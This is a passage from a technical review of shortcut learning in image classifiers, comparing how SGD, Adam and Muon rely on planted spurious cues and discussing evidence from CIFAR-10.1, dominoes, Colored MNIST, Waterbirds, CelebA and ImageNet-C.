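Jo and Bengio take their results as evidence that networks learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Fine detail such as fur or feathers is part of the animal, so it isn't necessarily spurious. The filters also leave visible artefacts, which could confuse a network that does use the object's shape. Jo and Bengio judged from sample pictures that people could still recognise the objects, but didn't measure how accurately they did so.

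Training on all three versions nearly closed the gaps. Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network anything deeper than tolerance of these particular filters, and the table partly supports them. Training on images with random frequencies removed made accuracy worse on images put through the low-frequency filter.

### An ordinary drop on new photographs

Accuracy can also fall when nobody has altered a cue. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new test images, now called CIFAR-10.1. They used the same image source as CIFAR-10, matched how often each search keyword occurred, and followed the original labelling instructions. A 110-layer ResNet scored 93.5% on the old test images and 85.2% on the new ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger comparison,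 with drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1.

The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is similar in size to some of the losses from changed backgrounds, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut. To show that a network relies on a cue, an experimenter has to change that cue and keep the rest of the image as constant as possible. Nobody knows what changed in CIFAR-10.1, and the new images may simply be harder.

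Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of easy and hard images. Suppose a network misclassifies 4% of easy images and 20% of hard ones. If the share of hard images rises from 10% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 94.4% to 88.0%, even if it never uses a spurious feature.

They also ruled out several other explanations. Random variation was too small to be the cause, and near-duplicates of training images in the old test set could account for at most one point. Retuning one network raised its accuracy on the new images by only 0.6 points. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half by less than half a point. However, the added images made up only 2% of the training set, so this is weak evidence that the two collections are alike.

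Recht and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, and found that the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. This is evidence against the concern that years of tuning on the old test set had made it a poor proxy for accuracy on new images, because the networks with the highest scores should then have gained little on CIFAR-10.1.

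A small drop would not have ruled out shortcuts either, because a cue present in both test sets works on both. In an extreme example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with tiny, deliberately added pixel changes and labels that matched those changes instead of the visible object. People would call most of these labels wrong, yet the networks scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, where guessing would give 10%. Patterns that people hardly notice can therefore also predict the labels of new photographs.

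### What small images leave out

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, about a hundredth as many as a typical ImageNet photograph, so a detail a few pixels wide takes up much more of the picture. Jo and Bengio's low-frequency filter removes waves shorter than about three pixels. If the same picture were 224 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet networks, those waves would be about 20 pixels long, enough to cover an animal's eye or ear. The filter therefore removes parts of objects as well as texture, and its effect may not carry over to the much finer textures of larger photographs.

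Backgrounds lose even more detail at this size. The background of a CIFAR-10 ship is often little more than an area of blue. That is enough to test whether a network uses the colour or rough texture of a scene, and researchers have measured background use in CIFAR-10 at low and high learning rates. But small images are less suited to studying recognisable surroundings, such as objects that often appear beside the target. CIFAR-10 also doesn't include object outlines, so researchers have to do extra work to separate object from background, and the separation is less precise when an outline may be only a few pixels from the edge of the picture.

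Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet networks, which use larger images, lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on a new test set, at least as much as most CIFAR-10 networks did. Prior training may matter more than image size. Most experiments on altered CIFAR-10 images start from random weights, while the Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on other photographs. A training setting that changes how quickly a new network picks up a cue may have less effect on one that can already recognise birds.

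## SGD against Adam on planted cues

Vasudeva and colleagues trained the same networks on the same data with SGD and with Adam, whereas most of the experiments so far did not vary the optimiser. They argue that networks trained with Adam use a wider range of features than those trained with SGD, and so depend less on the simplest one. They support this with proofs for small networks and experiments on planted and natural cues.

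### How far each weight moves

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight at step $t$. SGD subtracts $\eta\, g_t$ from the weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam first computes two averages over the steps so far, one of the gradients and one of their squares. Recent steps count most in both:

$$\hat{m}_t = \frac{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \beta_1^{\tau}\, g_{t-\tau}}{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \beta_1^{\tau}} \qquad \hat{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \beta_2^{\tau}\, g_{t-\tau}^2}{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \beta_2^{\tau}}$$

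It then divides the first average by the square root of the second:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t + \epsilon}}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly old gradients lose their influence. The last constant, $\epsilon$, is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

At the first step there is only one gradient to average, so $\hat{m}_0 = g_0$ and $\hat{v}_0 = g_0^2$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the fraction $\hat{m}_0 / \sqrt{\hat{v}_0}$ becomes $g_0 / |g_0|$, which is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1, so every weight moves by $\eta$. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ this happens at every step, and Adam becomes sign descent.

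Suppose one weight responds to a colour cue and has a gradient of 1.0, while another responds to the object's shape and has a gradient of 0.1. With $\eta = 0.01$, SGD moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.001, while sign descent moves both by 0.01. Under SGD, the model can use colour to fit most of the training images before the shape weight has moved far. Sign descent removes this difference in speed. If the cue had the smaller gradient, sign descent would speed up learning of the cue instead.

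After the first step, Adam's behaviour also depends on how steady the gradients are. If the shape gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9, its average is still 0.1, but the root of its average square is about 1. When Adam averages over many steps, it moves the shape weight only about a tenth as far as a weight with a steady gradient. So Adam enlarges a small gradient only if it keeps the same sign, which is less likely when batches are small and noisy.

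### Two features and a bent boundary

The proofs use points in three Gaussian clusters. In one simulation, the negative examples are centred on (−0.375, 0) and the positive ones on (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate separates the classes fairly well. The second is useless to a linear rule because positive examples lie both above and below the negative ones, but it helps a network that can learn a nonlinear boundary. The best boundary is close to the wedge $2x_1 + |x_2| = 0$. For example, the point (−0.05, 0.3) is much nearer to a positive cluster than to the negative one, but a rule that uses only the first coordinate would classify it as negative.

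Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer and output weights fixed at positive or negative values of equal size. They prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps eventually aligns every hidden neuron with the first coordinate. The network's decision boundary is then a straight line, and its decisions do not depend on the second coordinate.

Sign descent instead learns a bent boundary. In neurons with a positive output weight, the gradient for the weight on the second coordinate keeps the same sign throughout training. Sign descent moves this weight as far as the weight on the first coordinate, however small its gradient is, so these neurons end up pointing diagonally. In neurons with a negative output weight, the sign flips from step to step and the moves cancel. Summing all the neurons gives the boundary $3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$, which bends in the same way as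 the best boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, for a range of cluster shapes, this bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight line.

In the simulations, Adam was slightly more accurate than gradient descent. The gap was 0.32 percentage points with 5,000 training points, and the other reported gaps are between 0.2 and 0.62 points.

A further theorem covers Adam with very long averages, which is closer to how people use it, but only for clusters shrunk to single points. Adam and gradient descent differ less in this setting. For clusters in the proportions of the simulation above, the formulas imply that about 30% of neurons use both coordinates under Adam and about 15% under gradient descent.

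Both coordinates carry real information about the class in these data, so the theorems show that sign descent uses more features, but not that it favours a core feature over a spurious one. They also assume unlimited data and only two inputs, so there is no noise for a network to fit. The loss is linear, so the size of an example's effect on the weights doesn't depend on its margin. In the proofs of Shah and colleagues and of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the core feature is learned less well because examples with large margins stop contributing to the gradient. That cannot happen under a linear loss, so these theorems are only indirect evidence about a ResNet trained with cross-entropy.

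For linear models trained with the logistic loss, Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that Adam approaches the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, while gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the earlier example of two perfectly predictive features, one with values ten times as large as the other, Adam would give both the same weight. The larger feature would still dominate, supplying 10/11 of the margin, or about 91%, compared with 99% under gradient descent, but the smaller feature's share would be about nine times as large.

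Even this difference may depend on the batch size. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun construct datasets on which Adam provably reaches the same solution as gradient descent when each step uses one example. Similarly, in a simulation by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with all the data in each step, though still more bent than SGD's.

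### A coloured patch beside a digit

For their first test on images, Vasudeva and colleagues used MNIST digits at 14 by 14 pixels, with a coloured patch of 2 by 2 pixels in the top left corner. One class contained zeros with a red patch, and the other contained ones and twos with a green patch. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons until its training loss fell to 0.005, then swapped the patch colours in the test images. Accuracy on these images was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam.

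Stopping both networks at the same loss makes the comparison fairer, since neither had fitted the training data more closely than the other. But the paper gives only one learning rate for each optimiser (0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam).

A network that used only the patch would score 0%, so both networks must have used the digits to some extent. But the second class covers two of the three digits. If the three were equally common in the test set, always answering "one or two" would score about 67%, slightly more than the SGD network scored.

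Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a linear model and measured how often each network agreed with it. The SGD network gave the same answer on 95.5% of the test images and the Adam network on 84%. If both figures refer to the same linear model and the same recoloured images, the linear model must have scored about 70%, and the Adam network must have been right on nearly all the images where it disagreed with the linear model. This fits the claim that Adam's more complex boundary made better use of the digits.

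### Dominoes with some conflicting images

In the original dominoes, the digit always matched the label in training. In Vasudeva and colleagues' version, the digit didn't match in 5% or 1% of the images, while the photograph always did. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs, for two ResNets trained from random weights.

| Network and digit reliability | Optimiser | Ordinary images | Digit blacked out | Decoded |
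|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | SGD | 0.81% | 1.66% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, 95% | Adam | 14.17% | 20.63% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | SGD | 0.24% | 0.00% | 59.25% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | Adam | 9.60% | 18.31% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | SGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 60.42% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | Adam | 0.20% | 0.41% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | SGD | 0.16% | 0.00% | 47.60% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | Adam | 0.08% | 3.32% | 69.11% |

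Adam did better than SGD on every measure when the digit was 95% reliable, but it still did worse than chance on the hardest group of images. The better of the two Adam networks misclassified about 86% of its worst group, compared with almost all for SGD and half for random guessing.

When the digit was 99% reliable, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was close to zero for both optimisers. Vasudeva and colleagues write that Adam leads to significantly better metrics at both levels of reliability, but at 99% this is clearly true only of decoded accuracy. At that level, Adam's earlier layers encoded more about the photographs than SGD's did, but the original last layer used almost none of that information.

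The dominoes experiment also has the least evidence of tuning. Vasudeva and colleagues report a single initial learning rate for each optimiser, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. They train for up to 500 epochs or until convergence, but don't say whether the final losses matched. A rate of 0.001 is low for SGD on a ResNet with random starting weights, where 0.1 is common. Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious cues, so the low rate may have reduced SGD's robustness. Without results from a range of rates for both optimisers, it is unclear how much of the 13-point gap comes from Adam's update rule.

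### Waterbirds and CelebA

Vasudeva and colleagues tuned training more carefully in their experiments on photographs. They started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and, for the larger batches, tried a range of learning rates, momentum constants and weight decays for both optimisers. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Dataset and batch size | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group | SGD, average | Adam, average |
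|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 512 | 74.4% ± 3.3 | 76.0% ± 2.0 | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| Waterbirds, 128 | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA, 1,024 | 67.6% ± 1.8 | 77.2% ± 8.2 | 93.7% | 90.9% |
| CelebA, 128 | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 | 93.7% | 94.1% |

On Waterbirds, Adam's advantage is less than two points, which is within the spread between runs and small compared with the 11-point difference between earlier studies that used ordinary training on this dataset.

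Adam's only large gain over SGD was on CelebA, at almost 10 points, but the Adam runs varied widely and their average accuracy was nearly three points lower than SGD's. With smaller batches the gain shrank to about half a point, but $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ also differed. Vasudeva and colleagues kept the usual constants for the smaller batches, while the best values for the larger batches were 0.5 or practically zero, which makes Adam behave more like sign descent. The large gain may therefore need bigger batches, unusual constants or both.

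They chose all these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires cue labels for those images. A developer who doesn't know about the cue would have to choose by average accuracy, which could well favour SGD on CelebA with large batches.

Adam beat SGD by the most on two language tasks with small batches, where its worst-group accuracy was 13 and 26 points higher. On the second task, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower, so SGD may simply have trained poorly there.

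### A cue that Adam learns first and then drops

The most detailed evidence about training comes from synthetic data. Each example is a list of 50 values, all +1 or −1. The core feature is a complicated function of eight of them, and the cue is a single value that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues trained three-layer networks with SGD and with Adam at several learning rates, and compared them at similar training losses.

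Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. To test what the networks had encoded, the last layer was retrained to predict either the core function or the cue. For the core function, the correlation between the layer's output and the true values was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. For the cue, it was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam.

Vasudeva and colleagues tried four kinds of starting weights, and these results come from the kind that gave the largest difference in accuracy. With the default starting weights in PyTorch, a widely used software library, SGD scored 95.6% and Adam 97.3%, and their correlations with the core function were 0.75 and 0.84. Adam was ahead with all four kinds, but the gap of about two points is perhaps more typical of ordinary practice than the gap of eight.

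Both networks learned the cue early. The one trained with SGD kept it and gradually added part of the core function, while the one trained with Adam soon lost much of its information about the cue as it learned the core function. Adam's advantage here therefore appeared later in training, although equal step sizes could in principle let a network learn both features from the start.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of SGD suggests a possible reason. When the cue suppresses the gradient for the core feature, SGD's steps shrink too. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, so its steps can stay fairly large as long as their direction is steady. This explanation is untested because the proof does not cover Adam, and it also requires examples that conflict with the cue.

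### Evidence that favours SGD

Vasudeva and colleagues themselves describe the opposite view, that SGD generalises better than Adam on images, as a widely held consensus, citing a 2017 study by Wilson and colleagues. That study used test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. For *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models to compare how well optimisers generalise when the test data differ from the training data.

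Naganuma and colleagues compared three versions of SGD, two of them with momentum, against Adam and RMSProp. The ten datasets included Colored MNIST, ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, and two collections of online text. In-distribution accuracy did not differ significantly between the SGD versions and the other two optimizers. Out of distribution, Adam and RMSProp did worse on 10 of 12 tasks. When the researchers compared only models with the same in-distribution accuracy, the SGD versions did better on 11 of 12.

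This study searched many more settings than the dominoes experiment, but most of its tasks don't test a planted cue. In several, a network trains on one style of picture, such as photographs, and is tested on another, such as sketches. Others change the camera's location or rotate digits. Naganuma and colleagues call Colored MNIST an anomaly among the image datasets because higher validation accuracy goes with lower test accuracy there. The results therefore don't contradict Adam's gain on dominoes, but they count against a general claim that Adam makes image classifiers more robust to changed data.

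Tuning $\epsilon$ can also make Adam behave much like SGD. In the earlier example, with gradients of 1.0 and 0.1, a tiny $\epsilon$ gives equal first steps. With $\epsilon = 1$ the first weight moves about seven times as far as the second, and with $\epsilon = 100$ about ten times as far, as in SGD. Naganuma and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which found that well-tuned Adam never did worse than SGD with momentum, had allowed such large values. In their own experiments, they kept $\epsilon$ small enough that Adam still adapted its steps.

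Equal steps also have a drawback that the cluster theorems don't cover, because a small gradient may come from noise in the training images as well as from a neglected core feature. Naganuma and colleagues link their findings to a theoretical result by Zou and colleagues, in which Adam tends to fit noise in the data. Adam could pick up rare or faint cues in the same way. Yang and colleagues found Adam slightly more susceptible than SGD to patterns planted in only a few images, though the networks learned those patterns with either optimiser.

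Adam also does not prevent shortcut learning when the cue is common, since the networks Nam and colleagues trained with it came to rely on colours and corruptions.

Vasudeva and colleagues note that the richer features Adam learns are not always better, and that SGD's simplicity bias can help on data drawn like the training data. This bias can also help against a cue if SGD learns the core feature more readily than the cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives an example in which each MNIST digit comes with a single bright pixel, and SGD can outperform both Adam and Muon, depending on how bright the pixel is.

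## Muon and the strength of the cue

Keller Jordan and others published the Muon optimiser in 2024, and several developers now use it to train large language models. Like Adam, it enlarges small updates relative to big ones, but it works on patterns across a whole weight matrix instead of on single weights. This helps explain why brightness mattered in the pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues.

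### What one step does

The weights between two layers form a matrix $W$. Muon begins like SGD with momentum, adding each new gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + \nabla_W L(W_t)$$

A singular value decomposition then splits $M_t$ into simple patterns:

$$M_t = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each pattern connects one combination of inputs, $v_k$, with one combination of outputs, $u_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is its size. Muon keeps the patterns but sets every non-zero singular value to 1:

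$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

A small example shows how this differs from the other optimisers:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix contains a pattern of size 2.0, which responds when both inputs rise together, and a pattern of size 0.2, which responds when one rises and the other falls. SGD moves the weights ten times as far along the large pattern as along the small one. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, turns all four entries into 1, which removes the small pattern. Muon's update is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which contains both patterns at size 1.

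Computing this decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with Newton-Schulz iterations. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then repeats the following update, usually five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each repetition changes the singular values but not the patterns. In the example, the two values start at 0.995 and 0.100 and end at about 0.70 and 0.71. The final values are nearly equal, though still below 1, so the two patterns get almost the same step.

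Training a network with Muon also involves a second optimiser. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan recommends Muon only for a network's internal weight arrays, such as convolutional filters, and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the last layer and for parameters that are single numbers or vectors. The last layer determines how much each feature counts towards the answer, so a comparison between Muon and SGD may partly reflect how that layer was trained.

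### Two features in a linear network

Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a two-layer network with no activation function, trained on squared error, to see how Muon changes the order of learning. They simplify Muon by using the exact decomposition and omitting momentum. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues had earlier derived much the same result under slightly different assumptions in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025).

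The analysis assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tiny starting weights that already line up with the patterns in the data. The relation between inputs and labels then splits into separate components, each with a strength $s$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the size of one component in the first and second layers. The whole network contains that component at size $\sigma = ab$, and training has to bring $\sigma$ up to $s$. The component's share of the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$, so gradient descent with infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, gives

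$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab) \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal. Then $\sigma = a^2$, and

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2a\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2\sigma\,(s - \sigma)$$

Growth is slow at first because $\sigma$ is small, and slow at the end because little error is left. Starting from $\sigma_0$, the component reaches $s/2$ at time $\ln(s/\sigma_0 - 1)/(2s)$, so a strong component reaches its halfway point much sooner than a weak one.

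Simplified Muon discards the size of the gradient. Both $a$ and $b$ grow at a rate of 1 until their product reaches $s$, which gives

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

In an example with one component of strength 4 and one of strength 1, gradient flow starts at $\sigma_0 = 0.001$ and simplified Muon starts at practically zero.

| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, halfway | $t = 1.04$ | $t = 3.45$ |
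| Simplified Muon, finished | $t = 2$ | $t = 1$ |

The times can't be compared between the two rows, because the two methods move the weights by different amounts per unit of time and changing the learning rate would rescale the times in either row. The important difference is the order in which each method learns the components. Gradient flow learns the strong component first. Simplified Muon learns both at the same speed, and the weak one finishes first because it has less distance to cover.

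Suppose one component is a digit's shape and the other is a cue. If we stop each method when the stronger component is half learned, at $\sigma = 2$, the weaker one has reached about 0.008 under gradient flow and 1 under simplified Muon. The table gives the cue's share of everything learned by that point.

| | Gradient flow | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cue (cue 1, digit 4) | 0.4% | 33% |
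| Strong cue (cue 4, digit 1) | 99.6% | 67% |

Gradient flow therefore ignores a weak cue and relies almost completely on a strong one, while simplified Muon relies partly on the cue in both cases. The simplicity bias of SGD greatly reduced robustness in the dominoes experiments, but here it keeps the network from relying on the cue whenever the cue is the weaker feature.

Depth makes Muon's learning even more uniform. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues derive a formula for how much longer Muon takes to finish learning the component for the most common class than the one for the rarest. In one of their examples, where three classes make up 55%, 30% and 15% of the data, the formula gives 49% longer with one layer and 22% with two.

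The theory applies only loosely to image classifiers, for two reasons. In these linear networks, both methods reach the same solution, so the choice between them matters only if training stops early. And if a digit and a cue always appear together and indicate the same label, a linear network treats them as a single component and can't learn them at separate speeds. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore call the singular values a "good mental model" for nonlinear networks, and test this model experimentally.

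### One pixel for each digit

Every MNIST training image in the experiment had one added pixel, whose position depended on the digit. All the sevens had the pixel in one place, for example, and all the eights had it in another. The labels were correct, and either the pixel or the digit's shape was enough to predict them perfectly. The network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It trained on batches of 64 for 10 epochs, with a learning rate chosen separately for SGD, Adam and Muon.

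Four test sets measured what the network used:

| Test set | Image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Digit with its own pixel | Both agree |
| Digit only | Ordinary MNIST digit | Digit |
| Misaligned, scored by digit | Digit with another digit's pixel | Digit |
| Misaligned, scored by pixel | The same images | Digit that the pixel indicates |

In the misaligned images, a seven has the pixel that normally marks a six. A prediction can't match both the digit and the pixel, so comparing how often predictions match each one shows which feature has more influence on the network.

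At the default brightness of 1, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for much of training. Its accuracies on matched and digit-only images stayed about equal until digit-only accuracy peaked, and then they diverged. With Muon, they diverged earlier, so the network was already using the pixel when its digit-only accuracy peaked. On misaligned images at the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite. Adam also did worse than SGD. A 100-epoch run gave no sign that the SGD network would eventually switch to the pixel.

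The linear theory does not account for these final results, because it predicts a different order of learning but the same solution. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a network trained with cross-entropy has little left to learn once it fits the training images, so an early preference can persist. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the measured curves with curves based on assumed feature strengths. The shapes matched qualitatively, but the comparison does not predict the accuracies.

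SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on plain digits than Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon was ahead when the pixel was bright. Only the brightness changed, so this is better evidence for the role of cue strength than a comparison between unrelated datasets would be.

In two further versions, only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel. The images without it, of which there would be about 3,000 in the 95% version, did not contradict the cue, but the network had to classify them from the digit alone. All three optimisers then reached almost perfect peak accuracy on plain digits, so Dragutinović and colleagues compared them on misaligned digits instead. SGD again did best when the pixel was faint, but lost more accuracy than Muon and Adam as it became brighter. As with the patched dogs, testing only on images without the cue would not have revealed the shortcut.

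Peak accuracy is a generous measure because it is each network's best result on the altered test set among about 94 checkpoints, taken every 100 batches over 10 epochs. To stop training at the peak, a developer would need images in which the pixel is missing or wrong, since matched images wouldn't show when to stop. The peaks therefore describe what each optimiser could achieve with good validation data. SGD's advantage at the default brightness also appears at the end of training, but the comparison across brightness levels uses only peaks.

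### Muon with a dominant cue

The main evidence that Muon helps with planted cues comes from Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues. They used a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which a red or green background matched the label in 99% of training images. On images where the background conflicted with the label, a fully connected network trained with Muon did better than one trained with normalised gradient descent with momentum or with a sign-based optimiser. The advantage was largest early in training.

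They also measured the strength of the colour cue without training a classifier, by splitting the training images into patterns of variation. The patterns that accounted for most of the variation corresponded to colour, while weaker ones contained information about the digit's shape. A coloured background fills most of the image, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues' cue is a single pixel out of 784. Muon's lead on Colored MNIST therefore fits what the pixel experiment suggests for a strong cue.

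Their dominoes experiment, in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time, gave a similar result. With a ResNet-34, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training, as well as higher decoded accuracy. It was ahead of Adam early on, but Adam had caught up by the end. On CelebA, Muon beat SGD and was about level with Adam after longer training, and on a language task Adam did slightly better than Muon. Muon's main advantage in these tests is over SGD, and the earlier experiments with coloured patches and dominoes had already found a similar advantage for Adam.

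Their Muon also equalised the patterns less than usual, because they ran only one Newton-Schulz iteration per step. In the small example above, one iteration reduces the ratio between the two singular values from 10 to about 2. Muon with more iterations might have done better against these strong cues but worse against a faint one.

Muon also helps when some classes are rare. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues cut five of the CIFAR-10 classes to 250 images each and kept 5,000 in each of the others. A ResNet-18 trained with Muon recognised the rare classes better than networks trained with the other two optimizers from the Colored MNIST test. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reports similar findings for rare items in language data. The weak patterns in these cases contain information that the network needs, but a faint spurious cue is also a weak pattern, and Muon does not distinguish useful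 patterns from spurious ones.

### Corrupted photographs

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, for 300 epochs on ImageNet. They tested both on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's validation images corrupted in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. To measure how well the features transfer, they froze the networks and trained a new last layer on each of four other image datasets. All figures are percentage accuracies averaged over three runs.

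| Test | ResNet-18, Adam | ResNet-18, SGD | ResNet-18, Muon | ViT-S, Adam | ViT-S, SGD | ViT-S, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| Noise only | 19.8 | 23.2 | 24.5 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 55.9 |
| Blur only | 24.1 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Satellite images | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Flowers | 82.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
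| Food | 66.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Cars | 49.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 46.4 |

Muon beat Adam on every test in the table. It also clearly beat SGD on corrupted images with the vision transformer. On the ResNet, its overall lead over SGD was 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between runs, and SGD was slightly ahead on blur and on digital corruptions such as JPEG compression. On text with typing errors, GPT-2 models had a perplexity of 37.9 with Muon and 39.7 with Adam, where lower perplexity means better prediction of the text.

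Ruan and colleagues tuned the optimisers carefully, searching the same range of learning rates for each and choosing by accuracy on clean validation images, which requires no knowledge of the corruptions. But they matched the networks by training budget, not clean accuracy. A network that recognises more clean photographs will usually recognise more corrupted ones too, so part of Muon's lead may come from better overall performance.

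The paper connects the results to feature diversity, or how evenly a network spreads information over different directions. Its measure of diversity, "effective rank", averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam across the layers of the vision transformer. Diversity alone can't explain robustness, because Adam had the least diverse features and still beat SGD on corrupted images by about five points. The margin between the correct class and its closest competitor follows the robustness results better. At the last layer, it averaged 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

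A proof for a linear classifier supports the idea that Muon learns features more evenly. Each class has one feature that it shares with the other classes in its group, as dog breeds share features common to all dogs, and one feature of its own. If the two features are equally strong and each group has $n$ classes, Muon separates the groups $\sqrt{1+n}$ times as strongly as it separates the classes within a group. For a simplified Adam, the factor is $1+n$. With eight breeds per group, the factors are 3 and 9. At the same training loss, Muon's more balanced classifier has a larger average margin than Adam's. Its average margin is also larger than gradient descent's, except when the loss is extremely small.

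### Whether the findings conflict

The two seemingly opposed verdicts on Muon come from experiments that test different things. Ruan and colleagues did not plant a cue; they tested on ImageNet-C. The corruptions in ImageNet-C make the object harder to see, and they were not in the training images, so no network could have learned to use them as a shortcut. ImageNet photographs do contain natural cues such as backgrounds, but the test leaves their relation to the label intact. The results therefore can't be classed as a case of either a weak or a strong cue. The proof has no spurious feature either, since the shared feature and the class's own feature are both reliable, and using both evenly helps.

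The papers largely agree that Muon learns features more evenly than SGD does. This helps when the weaker features are reliable, as in that proof, or when the dominant feature is spurious, as in Colored MNIST, but it hurts when the weaker feature is spurious, as with the faint pixel. A general claim that Muon's features are more robust than Adam's or SGD's would therefore need support from tests with planted cues, and the evidence from such tests is mixed.

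Evenness doesn't explain all the results, though. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that Adam, like Muon, lacks SGD's simplicity bias, and on the pixel images Adam and Muon had the same weakness. But on corrupted photographs, the ResNets trained with Muon and with SGD scored almost the same, while the one trained with Adam scored more than three points lower. Some other property of Adam must matter there, perhaps the tendency to fit noise that Naganuma and colleagues suggested.

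The papers also use "transfer" in different senses. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to connect seven input sources with seven outputs, showing it only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. With SGD, the network learned one shared rule and was right on all 49, but with simplified Muon it failed on the pairs it had not seen. The network had to handle these pairs without further training, whereas Ruan and colleagues trained a new last layer for each task. A varied set of features is much more useful when labelled examples are available to choose among them. SGD's advantage may also be fragile, since it disappeared in a related test with a small transformer when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy.

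The evidence that SGD beats Muon on a faint cue comes from one small network and one kind of pixel on MNIST. Cue strength is a plausible explanation because the theory predicts the reversal and the experiment produced it, but neither shows at what brightness the reversal would occur for another network or dataset. Developers need to know how strong the cue is relative to the core feature, and they can't measure that without knowing what the cue is. CIFAR would be a natural next test because its objects are harder to learn than digits, so a fainter cue might already be the stronger feature. None of these three groups varied the strength of a planted cue in CIFAR photographs.

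## Learning rate, batch size and sharpness-aware minimisation

How much a network relies on a cue also depends on the optimiser's settings. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate and kept the rest of the training procedure fixed. On datasets with planted cues, most of their networks relied less on the cue at higher learning rates.

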